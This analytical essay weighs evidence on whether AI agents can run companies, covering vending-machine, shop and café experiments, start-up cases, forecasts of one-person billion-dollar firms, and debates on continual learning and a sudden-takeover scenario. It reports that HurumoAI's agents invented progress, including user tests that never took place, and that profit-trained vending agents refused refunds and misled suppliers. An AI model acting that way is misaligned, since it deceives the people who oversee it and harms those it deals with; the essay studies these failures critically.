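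Andon Labs bears the financial losses, but Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that the experiment also wastes the time of outsiders who did not choose to take part. A supplier who has to sort out a mistaken order, for example, gets nothing in return. The complaint is fair, and it would become serious if thousands of AIs tried to start companies in the hope that a few would succeed.

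Many cafés with human managers also lose money in their first year, and without a comparable human-run café, nobody can tell how much of the loss Mona caused. But both of Andon Labs' shops have had publicity that most new businesses could never afford. A human owner whose savings were running out would also have had a strong reason to change the business or close it by now. Petersson's explanation is that agents do better at simpler operations, and that cafés and shops are more complicated to run than vending machines.

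That makes his forecasts hard to accept. In June he said that AI could already take over a vending machine company, and would need perhaps two more years for something like Walmart and five for health care. His own agent was struggling with two people, and Walmart employs about two million. He also has a commercial interest in these forecasts, because in September Andon Labs began offering outside customers Pion, a platform meant to run any company autonomously.

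### Software companies, where nobody has to make coffee

An AI that sells software avoids most of the physical problems. The journalist Evan Ratliff tried this in 2025 with HurumoAI, a start-up whose executives and staff, apart from Ratliff, were AI agents. He gave the company its purpose, paid its bills and kept telling the agents what to do. The agents had names, job titles, email and Slack accounts, and notes that served as memory.

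The agents reported made-up progress, including user tests that never took place, and forgot tasks they had agreed to do. Most of the time they did nothing until someone prompted them, and then they could be hard to stop. After Ratliff joked about a company outing, they discussed plans for it until they had used up their prepaid credits. With human help, they produced a working app that wastes time on the internet on the user's behalf, but HurumoAI still had no revenue in May 2026.

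HurumoAI is useful evidence because its failures can't be blamed on missing stoves or low foot traffic. It is weaker evidence about the best agents of late 2026, because Ratliff started with commercial agents from 2025. The company was also partly the subject of a podcast, so an amusing failure was nearly as useful to him as a success.

Skyfall AI, a start-up based in Toronto and San Francisco, has proposed a more serious test. In July 2026, it announced that it would buy an existing business for up to $1 million and make an AI its chief executive, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026). The AI relies on world models, which simulate how a situation will develop. The founders first tried it on the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon, according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. Any loss would fall on the founders and their investors, who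 include Inovia Capital, Garage Capital and Fidelity, according to Hemmadi's *Skyfall AI wants to buy a small tech business* (2026).

The division of labour is clearer than in Andon Labs' shops. People will sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes, and the AI will do the rest. Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue within six months, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*. Even if Skyfall had bought a business on the day of its announcement, the six months would run until January 2027, so we can't yet judge from the plan what the AI can do.

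UNLEASH's *The AI CEO experiment is testing the wrong thing* (2026) welcomes Skyfall's promise to publish its failures but doubts that the test measures the right thing. Revenue is a poor target because an AI could double it by selling at a loss. The business will also come with a product and paying customers, so the AI will skip the part of a founder's work that simulations cannot test. And with only one company, a good result could be luck. Skyfall could address some of these problems by reporting profit and by publishing beforehand what a human buyer would expect the business to earn.

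Even if Skyfall succeeded, its company would still be far from a billion-dollar business. If $1 million buys a company with $500,000 in yearly sales, those sales would have to double 11 times to reach $1 billion. That would take five and a half years at Skyfall's target rate, and finding enough new customers would get harder with each doubling.

| | Who set the goal | Who stepped in | Who bore the losses | Result |
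|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs' staff, and customers who pointed out mistakes | The two companies | A loss |
| Project Vend, second phase | The same, with an AI chief executive setting sales targets | Staff who approved purchases and stopped bad deals | The two companies | Few weeks with a loss by the end of 2025 |
| Andon Market (Luna) | Andon Labs | Andon Labs on personnel, and the clerks every day | Andon Labs | At least $40,000 down after five months |
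| Stockholm café (Mona) | Andon Labs | Baristas | Andon Labs, with some wasted time for outsiders | Still unprofitable after seven months |
| HurumoAI | Ratliff | Ratliff and human helpers | Ratliff | No revenue by May 2026 |
| Skyfall | Skyfall's founders | People, for legal, banking and tax duties | Skyfall and its investors | First result due in 2027 at the earliest |

### The one-person billion-dollar company

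Businesses in which a person makes the decisions have made much more money. The best-known prediction about them comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In an interview released in February 2024, he said that he and some friends who also run technology companies had a betting pool on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. He thought AI would make such a company possible, but he did not give a year in public, so his prediction can't be proved wrong.

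Asked at an Anthropic developer event in May 2025 when there would be a billion-dollar company with one human employee, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered "2026". Some press accounts add that he was 70–80% confident. He restated the prediction in 2026. A forecaster who is 75% confident should be wrong a quarter of the time, so a single miss would not show that his confidence was misplaced, though it would count for more against someone who had been certain.

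In April 2026, the *New York Times* reported on Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs run by two brothers, Matthew and Elliot Gallagher. Medvi had $401 million in sales in 2025 and was on course for $1.8 billion in 2026. Matthew Gallagher had started it alone and used AI to write software, produce advertisements and answer customers. Altman told the newspaper that he appeared to have won his bet.

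The $1.8 billion is a projection of Medvi's sales in 2026, though many people who repeated the figure took it for the company's value. Medvi had no outside investors, so no funding round had valued it. A valuation of $1 billion would be about 2.5 times its 2025 sales, or a little over half of its projected 2026 sales. A buyer might pay that for a business with steady customers and healthy profits. But a buyer could reasonably offer much less for Medvi, because it resells other companies' drugs through doctors it doesn't employ, and a competitor could sign up the same suppliers.

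Medvi also has few employees because other companies employ the people who do most of the work. It hired two firms, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, to provide doctors, prescriptions, pharmacies, shipping and help with regulations. The Gallaghers mainly handled marketing and the website, and AI helped them do that with few staff. The doctors and pharmacists are still people, paid out of what customers spend. Entrepreneurs were putting their own brand on other companies' products long before LLMs existed. Medvi did it on an unusually large scale, at a time when demand for weight-loss drugs was very high.

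The US Food and Drug Administration had sent Medvi a warning letter about how it promoted its drugs before the newspaper's story appeared. Critics have also accused the company of advertising with AI-generated doctors and invented before-and-after photographs. If they are right, some of its sales depended on claims that a larger company, with lawyers checking its advertisements, would have been less likely to make. An investor would have to consider how much revenue Medvi would keep if regulators forced it to stop making them.

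Polsia has a single founder, which makes it closer in one respect to what Amodei described. It sells AI agents that are meant to build and run small businesses for its customers. Its reported valuation is $250 million, a quarter of the $1 billion in his prediction. The valuation is also weak evidence that the agents work, because investors are paying for what they hope Polsia will become. The profits of its customers' businesses would be much better evidence of what AI can do, especially if Polsia counted the businesses that failed.

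### Grading the prediction

Read strictly, Amodei's prediction requires a company that investors or a buyer have valued at $1 billion, with one human worker and no contractors doing the work of employees. Medvi fails all three conditions, and Polsia's valuation is only a quarter of the required amount. By this standard, neither of these leading candidates had fulfilled the prediction by December 2026.

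A milder version of the prediction would allow outsourcing, as Amodei's words do, because he was asked only about employees. Medvi would still fall short, because it has two brothers working there and no valuation. The missing valuation matters more than the second brother. A company with two workers would be almost as remarkable as a company with one, and nobody who made the prediction would have thought the difference important.

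The loosest reading of the prediction requires only that a tiny team use AI to build a business that might sell for $1 billion. Medvi may well qualify, depending on its profits and its trouble with regulators. But this reading makes the prediction much less striking, because Instagram, which used no LLMs, had only 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. The drop from 13 people to Medvi's two is a real change, though part of it comes from not counting the staff of Medvi's suppliers.

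Amodei's forecast is best judged a near miss. He was right that very small teams would soon reach sales that once required hundreds of employees, but wrong, or at least early, about the company he described. The Metaculus forecasters who put the chance of one before 2030 at 6% may have been too sceptical. Medvi's growth suggests that such a company could appear within a few years, particularly if its founder wants the distinction and structures the payroll to qualify.

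### How the cases measure up to the four milestones

None of these companies meets the first milestone, a one-person company worth $1 billion. None meets the second either, because none worth over $1 billion has an AI chief executive. Skyfall's purchase would be at most a thousandth of that size.

The vending machines at Anthropic come closest to the third milestone, in which AIs do a company's daily work while people own it and set its aims. By the end of 2025 the machines were making money in most weeks, but people were still approving purchases and cancelling bad deals, which is much more than a board of directors does for a human chief executive. If Petersson's description from June 2026 is accurate, an AI may since have reached this milestone, though only with a single vending machine. To confirm it, Andon Labs would have to publish the machine's accounts, including the cost of the AI,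 and a list of every human intervention.

None of these companies comes close to meeting the fourth criterion, Byrnes's. Andon Labs' seven vending machines had made $14,000 in sales by August 2025, about 1/71,000 of $1 billion. Medvi may reach $1 billion in yearly sales, but two people run it. At Andon Labs, people chose the kinds of business and provided the money, and they have kept the shop and the café open through losses that would have closed most start-ups.

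## Can language models learn enough to run a company for years?

The AI managers of 2026 repeatedly needed people to rescue them. Better models may need less rescuing, but Byrnes thinks LLMs will always need it, because running a company for years means forming new ideas, retaining them and building on them. His argument is strong for an LLM that stops changing after training and can learn only by taking notes, but weaker for one that keeps training while it works. It is also unclear how many new ideas a company needs.

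### What models get from imitation

An LLM stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the model learns to predict human writing, and every token provides a correction to the weights. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single signal of whether it was right or wrong. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, from the summer of 2026, Byrnes estimates that if RL used half the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model learns.

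Developers have moved towards RL anyway. OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that companies have made little progress in scaling pretraining since, and that the leading ones now add large amounts of RL after it.

One reader asked Byrnes why companies would devote a fifth of their computing to RL if it teaches models so little. The likely reason is that information varies in value. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is trivia, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, while RL improves the skills that companies sell. Byrnes agrees that RL matters a great deal in practice. But he claims that it mostly makes a model better at choosing among methods it has already learned from people, so the methods themselves are limited to what people know.

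The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Yue and colleagues (2025), whom Byrnes cites, found that when a model could solve a problem after RL, the same model without RL could usually solve it too, given about 1,000 attempts. Liu and colleagues (2025) claim that longer RL produces solutions that the original model never finds. Byrnes doubts that these solutions are really new, because RL could produce them by making the model more reliable at steps it can already take. For example, if a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the original model gets each step right 10% of the time, it would succeed once in 10^20 attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe. If RL raises the chance at each step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. Byrnes cautions that all these studies used older, openly available models.

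His example supports his view about where ideas come from well, but it also shows how far an LLM might get without new ones. Much of business consists of familiar steps, and the hard part for a founder is often doing them reliably and in the right order. If RL can train a model to succeed a third of the time at a task that was hopeless before, it could in principle do the same for running a company.

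The obstacle is that a founder's decisions take a long time to show results. Developers could reward a result that comes sooner, such as monthly profit, but an agent trained that way might learn to refuse refunds and mislead suppliers, as some agents did in the vending simulations. Developers could also train agents on simulated companies, but these would be only as good as their simulated customers.

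RL can create knowledge on a large scale when feedback is easy to get. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go and, in training runs of up to 72 hours, surpassed what people had worked out over centuries. He thinks RL on LLMs has done nothing comparable so far. But the rules of Go never change, a computer can play millions of games, and the winner is always clear, whereas a founder has none of these advantages.

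### The argument about continual learning

Byrnes makes his main argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026). He objects that people who work on LLMs tend to treat continual learning as a problem of losing track of information, which a longer context window or a better filing system could solve. By continual learning, he means something closer to how a person becomes a leading expert between the ages of 15 and 35. Notes couldn't replace those twenty years, because the expert has acquired new ways of thinking as well as more facts.

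Byrnes illustrates the difference with Dario Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If real human geniuses were sealed inside with a virtual world to live in for the equivalent of 100 years, he argues, they would develop entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. He is confident that LLMs with fixed weights would produce nothing of the kind, however long their context windows, though he allows that future LLMs might match the humans over a minute or so.

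Byrnes argues that a model can't learn how to learn by imitating people who do it, because the only practical way to get the result of a long learning process is to run that process. In a simpler example, a program learns the video game *Breakout* over a million rounds by adjusting its own weights, while an LLM-like model watches and learns to predict its moves. The developer then freezes the imitator's weights. The imitator may play like a beginner or an expert, since it has seen both. But to improve as the program did, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million rounds of weight changes without changing any of its own weights.

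Critics replied that an LLM can store new knowledge by writing notes to itself and reading them later. Byrnes answered by describing an experiment that he says nobody has done. A developer would train an LLM on data with all traces of linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the LLM could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

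Byrnes's reason is that an LLM produces each token by passing its text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. Concepts also build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. He thinks that understanding a long series of unfamiliar concepts, each depending on the last, takes more successive steps than the layers provide. In his view, notes don't help because the model has to make sense of them from scratch for every new token, as it does with a textbook. A human student's brain would change as she studied, so after a few weeks she would find the same sentences easy.

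One commenter disputed this. Each token an LLM writes goes back into the first layer, so a chain of notes can carry reasoning through many more steps than the model has layers. With enough RL, a model might learn to write explanations that suit its early layers, notice when one has failed and try another. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that RL is an inefficient way to teach it.

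Byrnes and the commenter disagree about whether a model can restate new concepts in terms it already understands. This looks easy for one or two levels of new concepts. A matrix, for example, can be explained as a grid of numbers to a model that hasn't learned linear algebra. But the explanations grow quickly as more levels are added. If each new concept rests on three from the level below, a full explanation in familiar terms has 27 parts after three levels and about 59,000 after ten. A person avoids this growth because each concept becomes familiar before the next one arrives. An LLM would avoid it only if a brief definition in its notes could make a concept equally familiar, which the commenter hopes is possible and Byrnes denies. Notes could therefore be adequate for a modest amount of new thinking but useless for inventing a science.

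### How much does a founder have to learn?

The commenter also argued that automating AI research may not require much continual learning, because the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts and plenty of easy discoveries remain. The same reasoning applies even better to business. Most companies that reach $1 billion in sales did not have to invent a field of knowledge, and an LLM's training data includes many thousands of discussions of margins, cash flow, hiring and pricing.

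A founder has to learn the company itself, including which customers pay late, what a key engineer cares about and why the product changed two years ago. Someone who reads, hears and says 20,000 words each working day accumulates about 25 million in five years. A context window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, so the full record would fill it about 33 times. Human founders forget most of those words and still do the job, so good summaries might be enough for a model.

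Language models might not be able to learn enough, because the facts about a company depend on one another. Byrnes says that LLMs are most likely to fail when working with a firm's private and peculiar software, where many connected details appear nowhere on the internet. A five-year-old company is full of such details. The business experiments so far are consistent with his view. The best agents coped with one simulated vending machine for a year, but in more complicated businesses Luna forgot its own policy and GLM-5.3-Flash repeated a mistake it had already corrected. Avoiding those mistakes required no new concepts, so they are better evidence of poor note-keeping than of the limit Byrnes describes.

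His argument is stronger when a company depends on something new. He imagines Grog, a man from 30,000 BC, trying to design a cheaper laser sensor with a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks. Grog could look up the safe limit for a pulsed laser, but he wouldn't know what a laser was, and every explanation would contain more words he didn't know. An LLM already understands lasers. It would be in Grog's position only if the company's success came to depend on knowledge that people, or the company's own AIs, developed after its training.

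Retraining could help there. Instead of relying on notes, a company's AI could update its own weights every week with the experience it has collected. Byrnes's essay leaves open whether anyone could make this work, though he says the learning would come from the program that updates the weights rather than from imitation. Elsewhere he has said that he expects it to fail for a closed group of LLMs, but he hasn't given a full argument. The lack of a full argument against retraining is a large gap in the case against LLMs, since a developer who wants an AI to run a company has no reason to keep its weights frozen.

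Neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive. One of Byrnes's readers pointed to a cheaper method that Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published in February 2026. A second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to the LLM's weights, so the LLM can recall the contents without rereading them. Byrnes did not accept this as real continual learning, and he has a point. Storing a document is easier than building on it, and a company would need hundreds of updates that each build on the last. An AI would also have to judge which of its experiences were worth learning from. If engineers chose for it, they would be giving help that Byrnes's criterion forbids.

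### Do people learn faster, or do they start ahead?

Much of the confidence that LLMs lack something basic comes from how little experience people seem to need to learn. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay from June 2026, begins with striking comparisons.

| Skill | A person's experience | A machine's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | A few dozen hours of practice | About 200 million miles on public roads without a driver (Waymo) |
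| The strategy game *StarCraft II* | Well under a year of play | About 18 years of human games, then 13,300 years of playing itself (AlphaStar) |
| Language | About 100 million words by age 12 | Tens of trillions of tokens (a leading LLM) |

According to the essay, the human figures leave out most of the learning. A teenager who takes driving lessons has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and how people behave. The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize ladders, keys and monsters. People finished the original in under two minutes, but when the researchers hid the main visual clues together, they took over 20 minutes and explored almost at random. Most of the changes hardly affected an RL program playing a related game, because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders.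 LLMs, like people, start with prior knowledge, and can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the instructions once.

Brain size may explain some of the rest. The essay estimates that the human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Claude Mythos. Larger networks need less data to reach the same accuracy, but size can account for only a small part of the gap. A commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized* points out that, by the usual formula for LLMs, even an unlimited number of weights would cut the data required only about tenfold, while people seem to need between a thousand and a million times less data than LLMs.

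Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with all of a self-driving company's data. But he argued that the teenager's fast learning still needs explaining, because nobody has a general learning program that could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If such a program existed, he said, companies would have used it instead of spending years on specialised systems. He also doubted that rich sensory experience explains the difference. Vision supplies over 99% of the data that reaches the brain, yet people who are both deaf and blind are about as capable as anyone else, except where sight or hearing is directly needed.

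The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even counting only working hours, two years is more than 100 times the 30 hours a learner takes. The estimate therefore implies that people have some advantage, in how they learn or in what they start with, that nobody has yet reproduced.

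Experience is scarcer in business than in driving. A founder may make only a few dozen major decisions in five years, and no AI can practise on 13,300 years of real companies. The most promising approach in the essay for such cases is an AI that learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. One such program, EfficientZero V2, beat the average human score on a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. Another, Dreamer 4, learned to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the actual game during training. Customers are harder to model than *Minecraft*, and an AI that practised on a mistaken model of them would learn to make decisions that suit the model rather than real customers.

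The writer agrees that LLMs lack this ability, and thinks continual learning in areas that are hard to simulate or check will probably require both learned models of this kind and a way to update the weights from recent experience. Both the writer and Byrnes therefore expect that AI will need something more before it can learn on the job as people do. The writer expects the additions to resemble today's methods, whereas Byrnes expects a new paradigm to replace LLMs altogether.

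### Does reliability collapse when tasks are long or new?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of AI, reached a similar conclusion from watching how LLMs fail. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), he observed that an LLM may do one task superbly and fail at another so similar that anyone who could do the first could do the second. He inferred that LLMs are competent at problems whose solutions appear in their training data and at problems close to those. They seem more general because nobody knows everything the data contains.

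On this view, long tasks are hard because each decision adds details, until the situation no longer resembles anything the agent has memorised, even if it recognised the problem at the start. Ruthenis cited programming agents that broke down once the software became complicated and game-playing agents that got stuck in loops. He expected RL to make LLMs reliable at fixed tasks where a computer can easily check the result, but not elsewhere. He also argued that if LLMs had any real capacity for independent action, it would have shown in the crude agents that hobbyists built in early 2023.

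That last argument is weak because it assumes that the capacity is either present from the start or permanently absent. An ability can be too weak to notice when models have a time horizon of four minutes, as in 2023, and obvious when they reach 12 hours. A commenter also complained that the evidence Ruthenis would accept against his view amounted to AGI itself. Another defended him, arguing that there may be no reliable warning signs short of AGI. If so, his view is hard to test before it matters. Two newer tests bear directly on his claim about novelty.

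ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation that come without instructions. Players must experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Using fewer actions earns a higher score, so the score is not simply the percentage of games won. People can solve every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Those scores are for unpublished games. Astra's score comes from the standard harness (the software connecting a model to the games), which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons.

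This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Ruthenis's view. The models could not have memorised solutions to unpublished games, and they improved greatly in six months. But they may have trained on many similar games, which would make the unpublished ones less new than they look. The games also use ideas found in any model's training data, such as moving objects and matching shapes. A player who works out a game's rules has learned something on the job, but needs it only for that game. The score does not depend on remembering it months later or using it to understand something harder.

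Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which includes OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The weights were the same, so better context management closed nearly all of the remaining gap. For tasks of this length, that supports Byrnes's critics, who think notes and long contexts can achieve much of what learning would.

Unsolved math problems are a harder test of novelty, because their solutions can't be in the training data. Epoch AI's FrontierMath project includes open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved 2 of 68 (3%) in a run with a fixed budget. By contrast, Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on FrontierMath's hardest set of problems with known answers.

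The low figure doesn't show that LLMs are worse than people at new problems. Mathematicians have also failed to solve these problems, some for decades, and few experts would solve even two on a fixed budget. A larger budget might also have produced more solutions. A high figure wouldn't have settled the argument with Byrnes either. He notes that mathematicians could follow a recent AI proof about distances between points without learning a new way of thinking, so an AI can solve an open problem by combining existing ideas in a way nobody had tried. The result also counts separate problems, so it doesn't show whether working on one made the AI better at the next.

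To test whether an AI learns on the job, researchers could give it a long series of related problems, let it keep its notes or update its weights, and compare its later results with those of a copy that started afresh on each problem. Shi and colleagues came close to such a test when they compared early and late periods in AutoVend.

### What does revenue show?

Paul Christiano and Byrnes debated in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, whether LLMs' revenue was evidence about their limits. Christiano estimated that LLMs were bringing in about $1 billion a year and thought this was a reasonable measure of how much they could automate and how widely. He thought it wasn't obvious in advance where imitating people would stop being useful. It might work for customer support but not for difficult debugging, or for debugging but not for designing new AI systems. He said that if LLMs kept becoming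 more useful every year, he would grow more sceptical of claims that some fundamental divide lay ahead, even if critics could still say that each achievement wasn't real thinking.

Byrnes replied that anyone surprised by LLMs, including himself, should change their mind somewhat. But he learned little more from the revenue once he had accounted for what the models could do. A billion dollars was tiny compared with an information technology industry worth over $1 trillion a year, and he was mostly surprised that the figure was so low. He expected LLMs to level off while they still mainly assisted skilled people rather than replacing them, though he admitted he could be wrong.

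LLM revenue has since grown far beyond the level Christiano and Byrnes were discussing. Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion, though a report in August had put it at just over $40 billion. If the $65 billion and $70 billion figures are roughly right, the two companies' combined annualized revenue was about $135 billion, over 100 times Christiano's estimate for all LLMs. That is more than a tenth of the trillion dollars Byrnes used for comparison, so his description of LLM revenue as tiny no longer holds.

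Christiano's condition has therefore been met, and LLMs have passed some of the points where a divide might have been. In 2023 he was unsure whether they would manage difficult debugging. By 2026, Byrnes himself was using software debugging as an example of what they do best. That should reduce confidence in any new claim about where LLMs must stop, including the claim that they will stop at continual learning.

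Large revenues from LLMs should not much reduce doubt that they can run a company alone, because a very good assistant could earn as much. If 30 million professionals each used $4,500 worth of LLM services a year, the total would be $135 billion, and they could all still be choosing the tasks and catching the mistakes. Ruthenis argues that users often supply the crucial part without noticing, by picking the one good idea from several that an LLM proposes. That choice may take only seconds, but an LLM that can't make it can't do the job alone. Customers pay for work that they and the LLM do together, so total revenue doesn't show how much the LLM could have done without them.

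The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used revenue to argue the opposite of Christiano's point. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argued that AI had earned little outside programming because the models lacked the necessary abilities, not because businesses are slow to adopt new technology. He cited Byrnes's observation that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy straight away, as a true AGI would. Patel was probably right that an AI able to do any office job unaided would not have to wait decades for customers. But OpenAI's reported revenue has more than tripled since 2025, which somewhat weakens an argument based on low earnings.

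A more informative measure would be the revenue from work that customers hand over completely, compared with the hours people spend directing and correcting it. If revenue per hour of supervision rose every year with no sign of levelling off, Byrnes's limit would become hard to defend. If revenue grew but each dollar still required as much supervision, LLMs would be selling well as tools without getting closer to being able to run a company.

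## What is the "brain in a box" scenario, and how strong is the case for it?

In the "brain in a box" scenario, a small team with little computing power builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to superhuman almost overnight. The scenario's best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the version discussed ten or twenty years ago, recursive self-improvement produces this change in days, weeks or perhaps months. The resulting superintelligence is indifferent to whether humans live, and soon wipes them out.

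LLMs have developed differently, improving over years, in public, at companies with enormous data centres. Christiano has said he doubts Yudkowsky's judgement partly because Yudkowsky expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Byrnes thinks that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance now believe LLMs are on a smooth path to ASI. He disagrees, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he defends most of the "brain in a box" scenario.

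Byrnes thinks the scenario doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought human brains and institutions were so inefficient that an AI would soon far outdo them at AI research. Byrnes argues that whatever made an AI a great researcher would also make it great at everything else, so it would have passed the decisive point before it began to improve itself. Self-improvement might shorten the final stage. In his version, the speed comes from the algorithm, which he thinks is fairly simple and needs very little computing power.

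### An algorithm that fits in the genome

Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks all of it runs more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out knowing almost nothing. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the six layers do, and computer simulations based on these theories can do nothing useful. Byrnes argues that a correct theory would give a program that could do what the cortex does, including founding and running billion-dollar companies.

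Byrnes has a second argument for readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform. Whatever the brain's algorithm is, its design has to fit in the genome. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data, and one of Byrnes's readers estimated that about one megabyte of it codes for the brain. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design their ancestors had on the savannah, where they needed none of these things.

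This is a good argument that the algorithm is short, but a short program can still be very hard to find. One megabyte is about 20,000 lines of ordinary computer code, which is enough room for many separate ideas. Greenblatt points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet researchers needed many years to develop one. Byrnes uses the genome only to limit how complicated the algorithm can be, and doesn't expect anyone to read the algorithm out of the DNA.

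Evolution may also have done much of the brain's learning in advance. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an earlier essay by Byrnes, describes a school of thought that compares the brain to a learning algorithm trained on millions of lifetimes instead of one. On this view, a baby starts with a lot of finely tuned machinery that programmers would have to reproduce. Byrnes mostly rejects this. He accepts that evolution tuned some things, such as how the parts of the network connect, but thinks a small team could work these out by trial and error.

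One reader of his 2025 essay objected that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful when it appears, so the brain probably combines many innovations, perhaps 20, that each help a little without the rest. On this view, researchers who had found a few of them would have a weak system and a lot of work left. Another reader replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have a useless heap of metal until the last piece is in place.

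The steam engine shows how progress could be sudden for people who copy a finished design. Most AI researchers instead keep whatever works best on the problems they have, which is closer to evolution's method. The comparison with chimpanzees, which suggests that the last step to human intelligence was small, has a similar weakness. Chimpanzees already had the results of hundreds of millions of years of brain evolution, and an AI developer would need those too.

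People also owe much of their ability to what earlier people worked out. One reader objected that a child raised without other humans doesn't grow up to invent anything. Byrnes replied with the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created among themselves without having learned any language with a grammar. This supports his claim that brains can do more than copy. It is weak evidence that they could do the same for science or business, which took thousands of years to build up, but an AI could learn those from a library. Byrnes thinks free access to the internet and some simple virtual worlds would probably be an adequate education for it.

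### Do LLMs already have it?

Byrnes's argument also depends on LLMs lacking this algorithm. He gives his reasons in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, and they apply much more strongly to a model with frozen weights than to one that keeps training.

Some readers of *Foom & Doom 1* questioned whether the cortex has any secrets left to discover. One, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain), thought that the cortex and LLMs do roughly the same thing: build a model that predicts the world. On this view, LLMs are missing the deeper parts of the brain, and AGI would be an LLM with some additions. Another reader cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning has already found many of the cortex's secrets. This reader also noted that researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the network design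 behind LLMs, that match it without clearly beating it. That could mean that scale matters more than design or, as someone replied, that all these designs share the same flaw.

Nobody can settle whether AGI will be an LLM with additions until we understand how the cortex works. The answer matters a great deal for the scenario, because if AGI does turn out that way, the companies that own the best LLMs are in the best position to build it, and a team in a basement is in one of the worst.

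### A founder that works things out

Byrnes argues that a system with the right algorithm could run a company without anyone preparing it for that business. Many economists expect that people will have to do research to adapt AI to a new field such as industrial design, while people who expect AGI from LLMs think other AIs will do that research. Byrnes thinks the research won't be needed. He points out that eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and those who want to do industrial design learn how. Similarly, a person operating an unfamiliar robot improves within hours, without needing a new brain design.

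A commenter accepted the difference but doubted that it mattered much. People also go to school and practise, the commenter argued, and if an AI can write its own exercises quickly and cheaply, a customer won't care whether it "just learned" or ran a training project on itself. The commenter is right by Byrnes's criterion, as long as the AI does all of this alone. The experiments with shops and vending machines suggest that today's agents don't do it alone.

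Learning fast may also help less in business, because results often take time to arrive. Byrnes imagines an ASI that has never heard of cryptocurrency spending a day reading about it and trying out the code. Because the ASI thinks so fast, that day would be like months or years of study, and it would end up understanding the subject more deeply than any human expert. But cryptocurrency is mostly text and software. An AI that sells yearly subscriptions has to wait a year to see how many customers renew, however fast it thinks. It could learn more from that year than a person would, by running hundreds of small trials at once and studying other firms' records. Each trial would still cost money, and some would damage the company's reputation.

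Human founders face the same delays, and a few of them succeed, so slow feedback doesn't make the task impossible for a machine that learns as well as they do. But it removes most of the advantage of speed, so an AI a hundred times as fast as a person would not build a company a hundred times as quickly.

### Is one gaming card enough?

Byrnes's most surprising claim is his guess that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and also train it from scratch. *Foom & Doom 1* puts the training computation at a thousandth of what developers used for LLMs in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4, mostly in that year, with an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic), so Byrnes's figure would be about 2 × 10^22.

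The card in his 2023 essay, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second. At that rate, the training would take about seven and a half years. With less precise numbers, the card can run up to about ten times faster, which would cut the time to eight months. Byrnes says that one card might take "many months", but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and to finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s could do the job in 23 days at full speed, or in about two months at the 40% of full speed that is common in practice. His numbers are therefore roughly consistent with one another, if a little optimistic, and almost any university department could obtain ten H100s.

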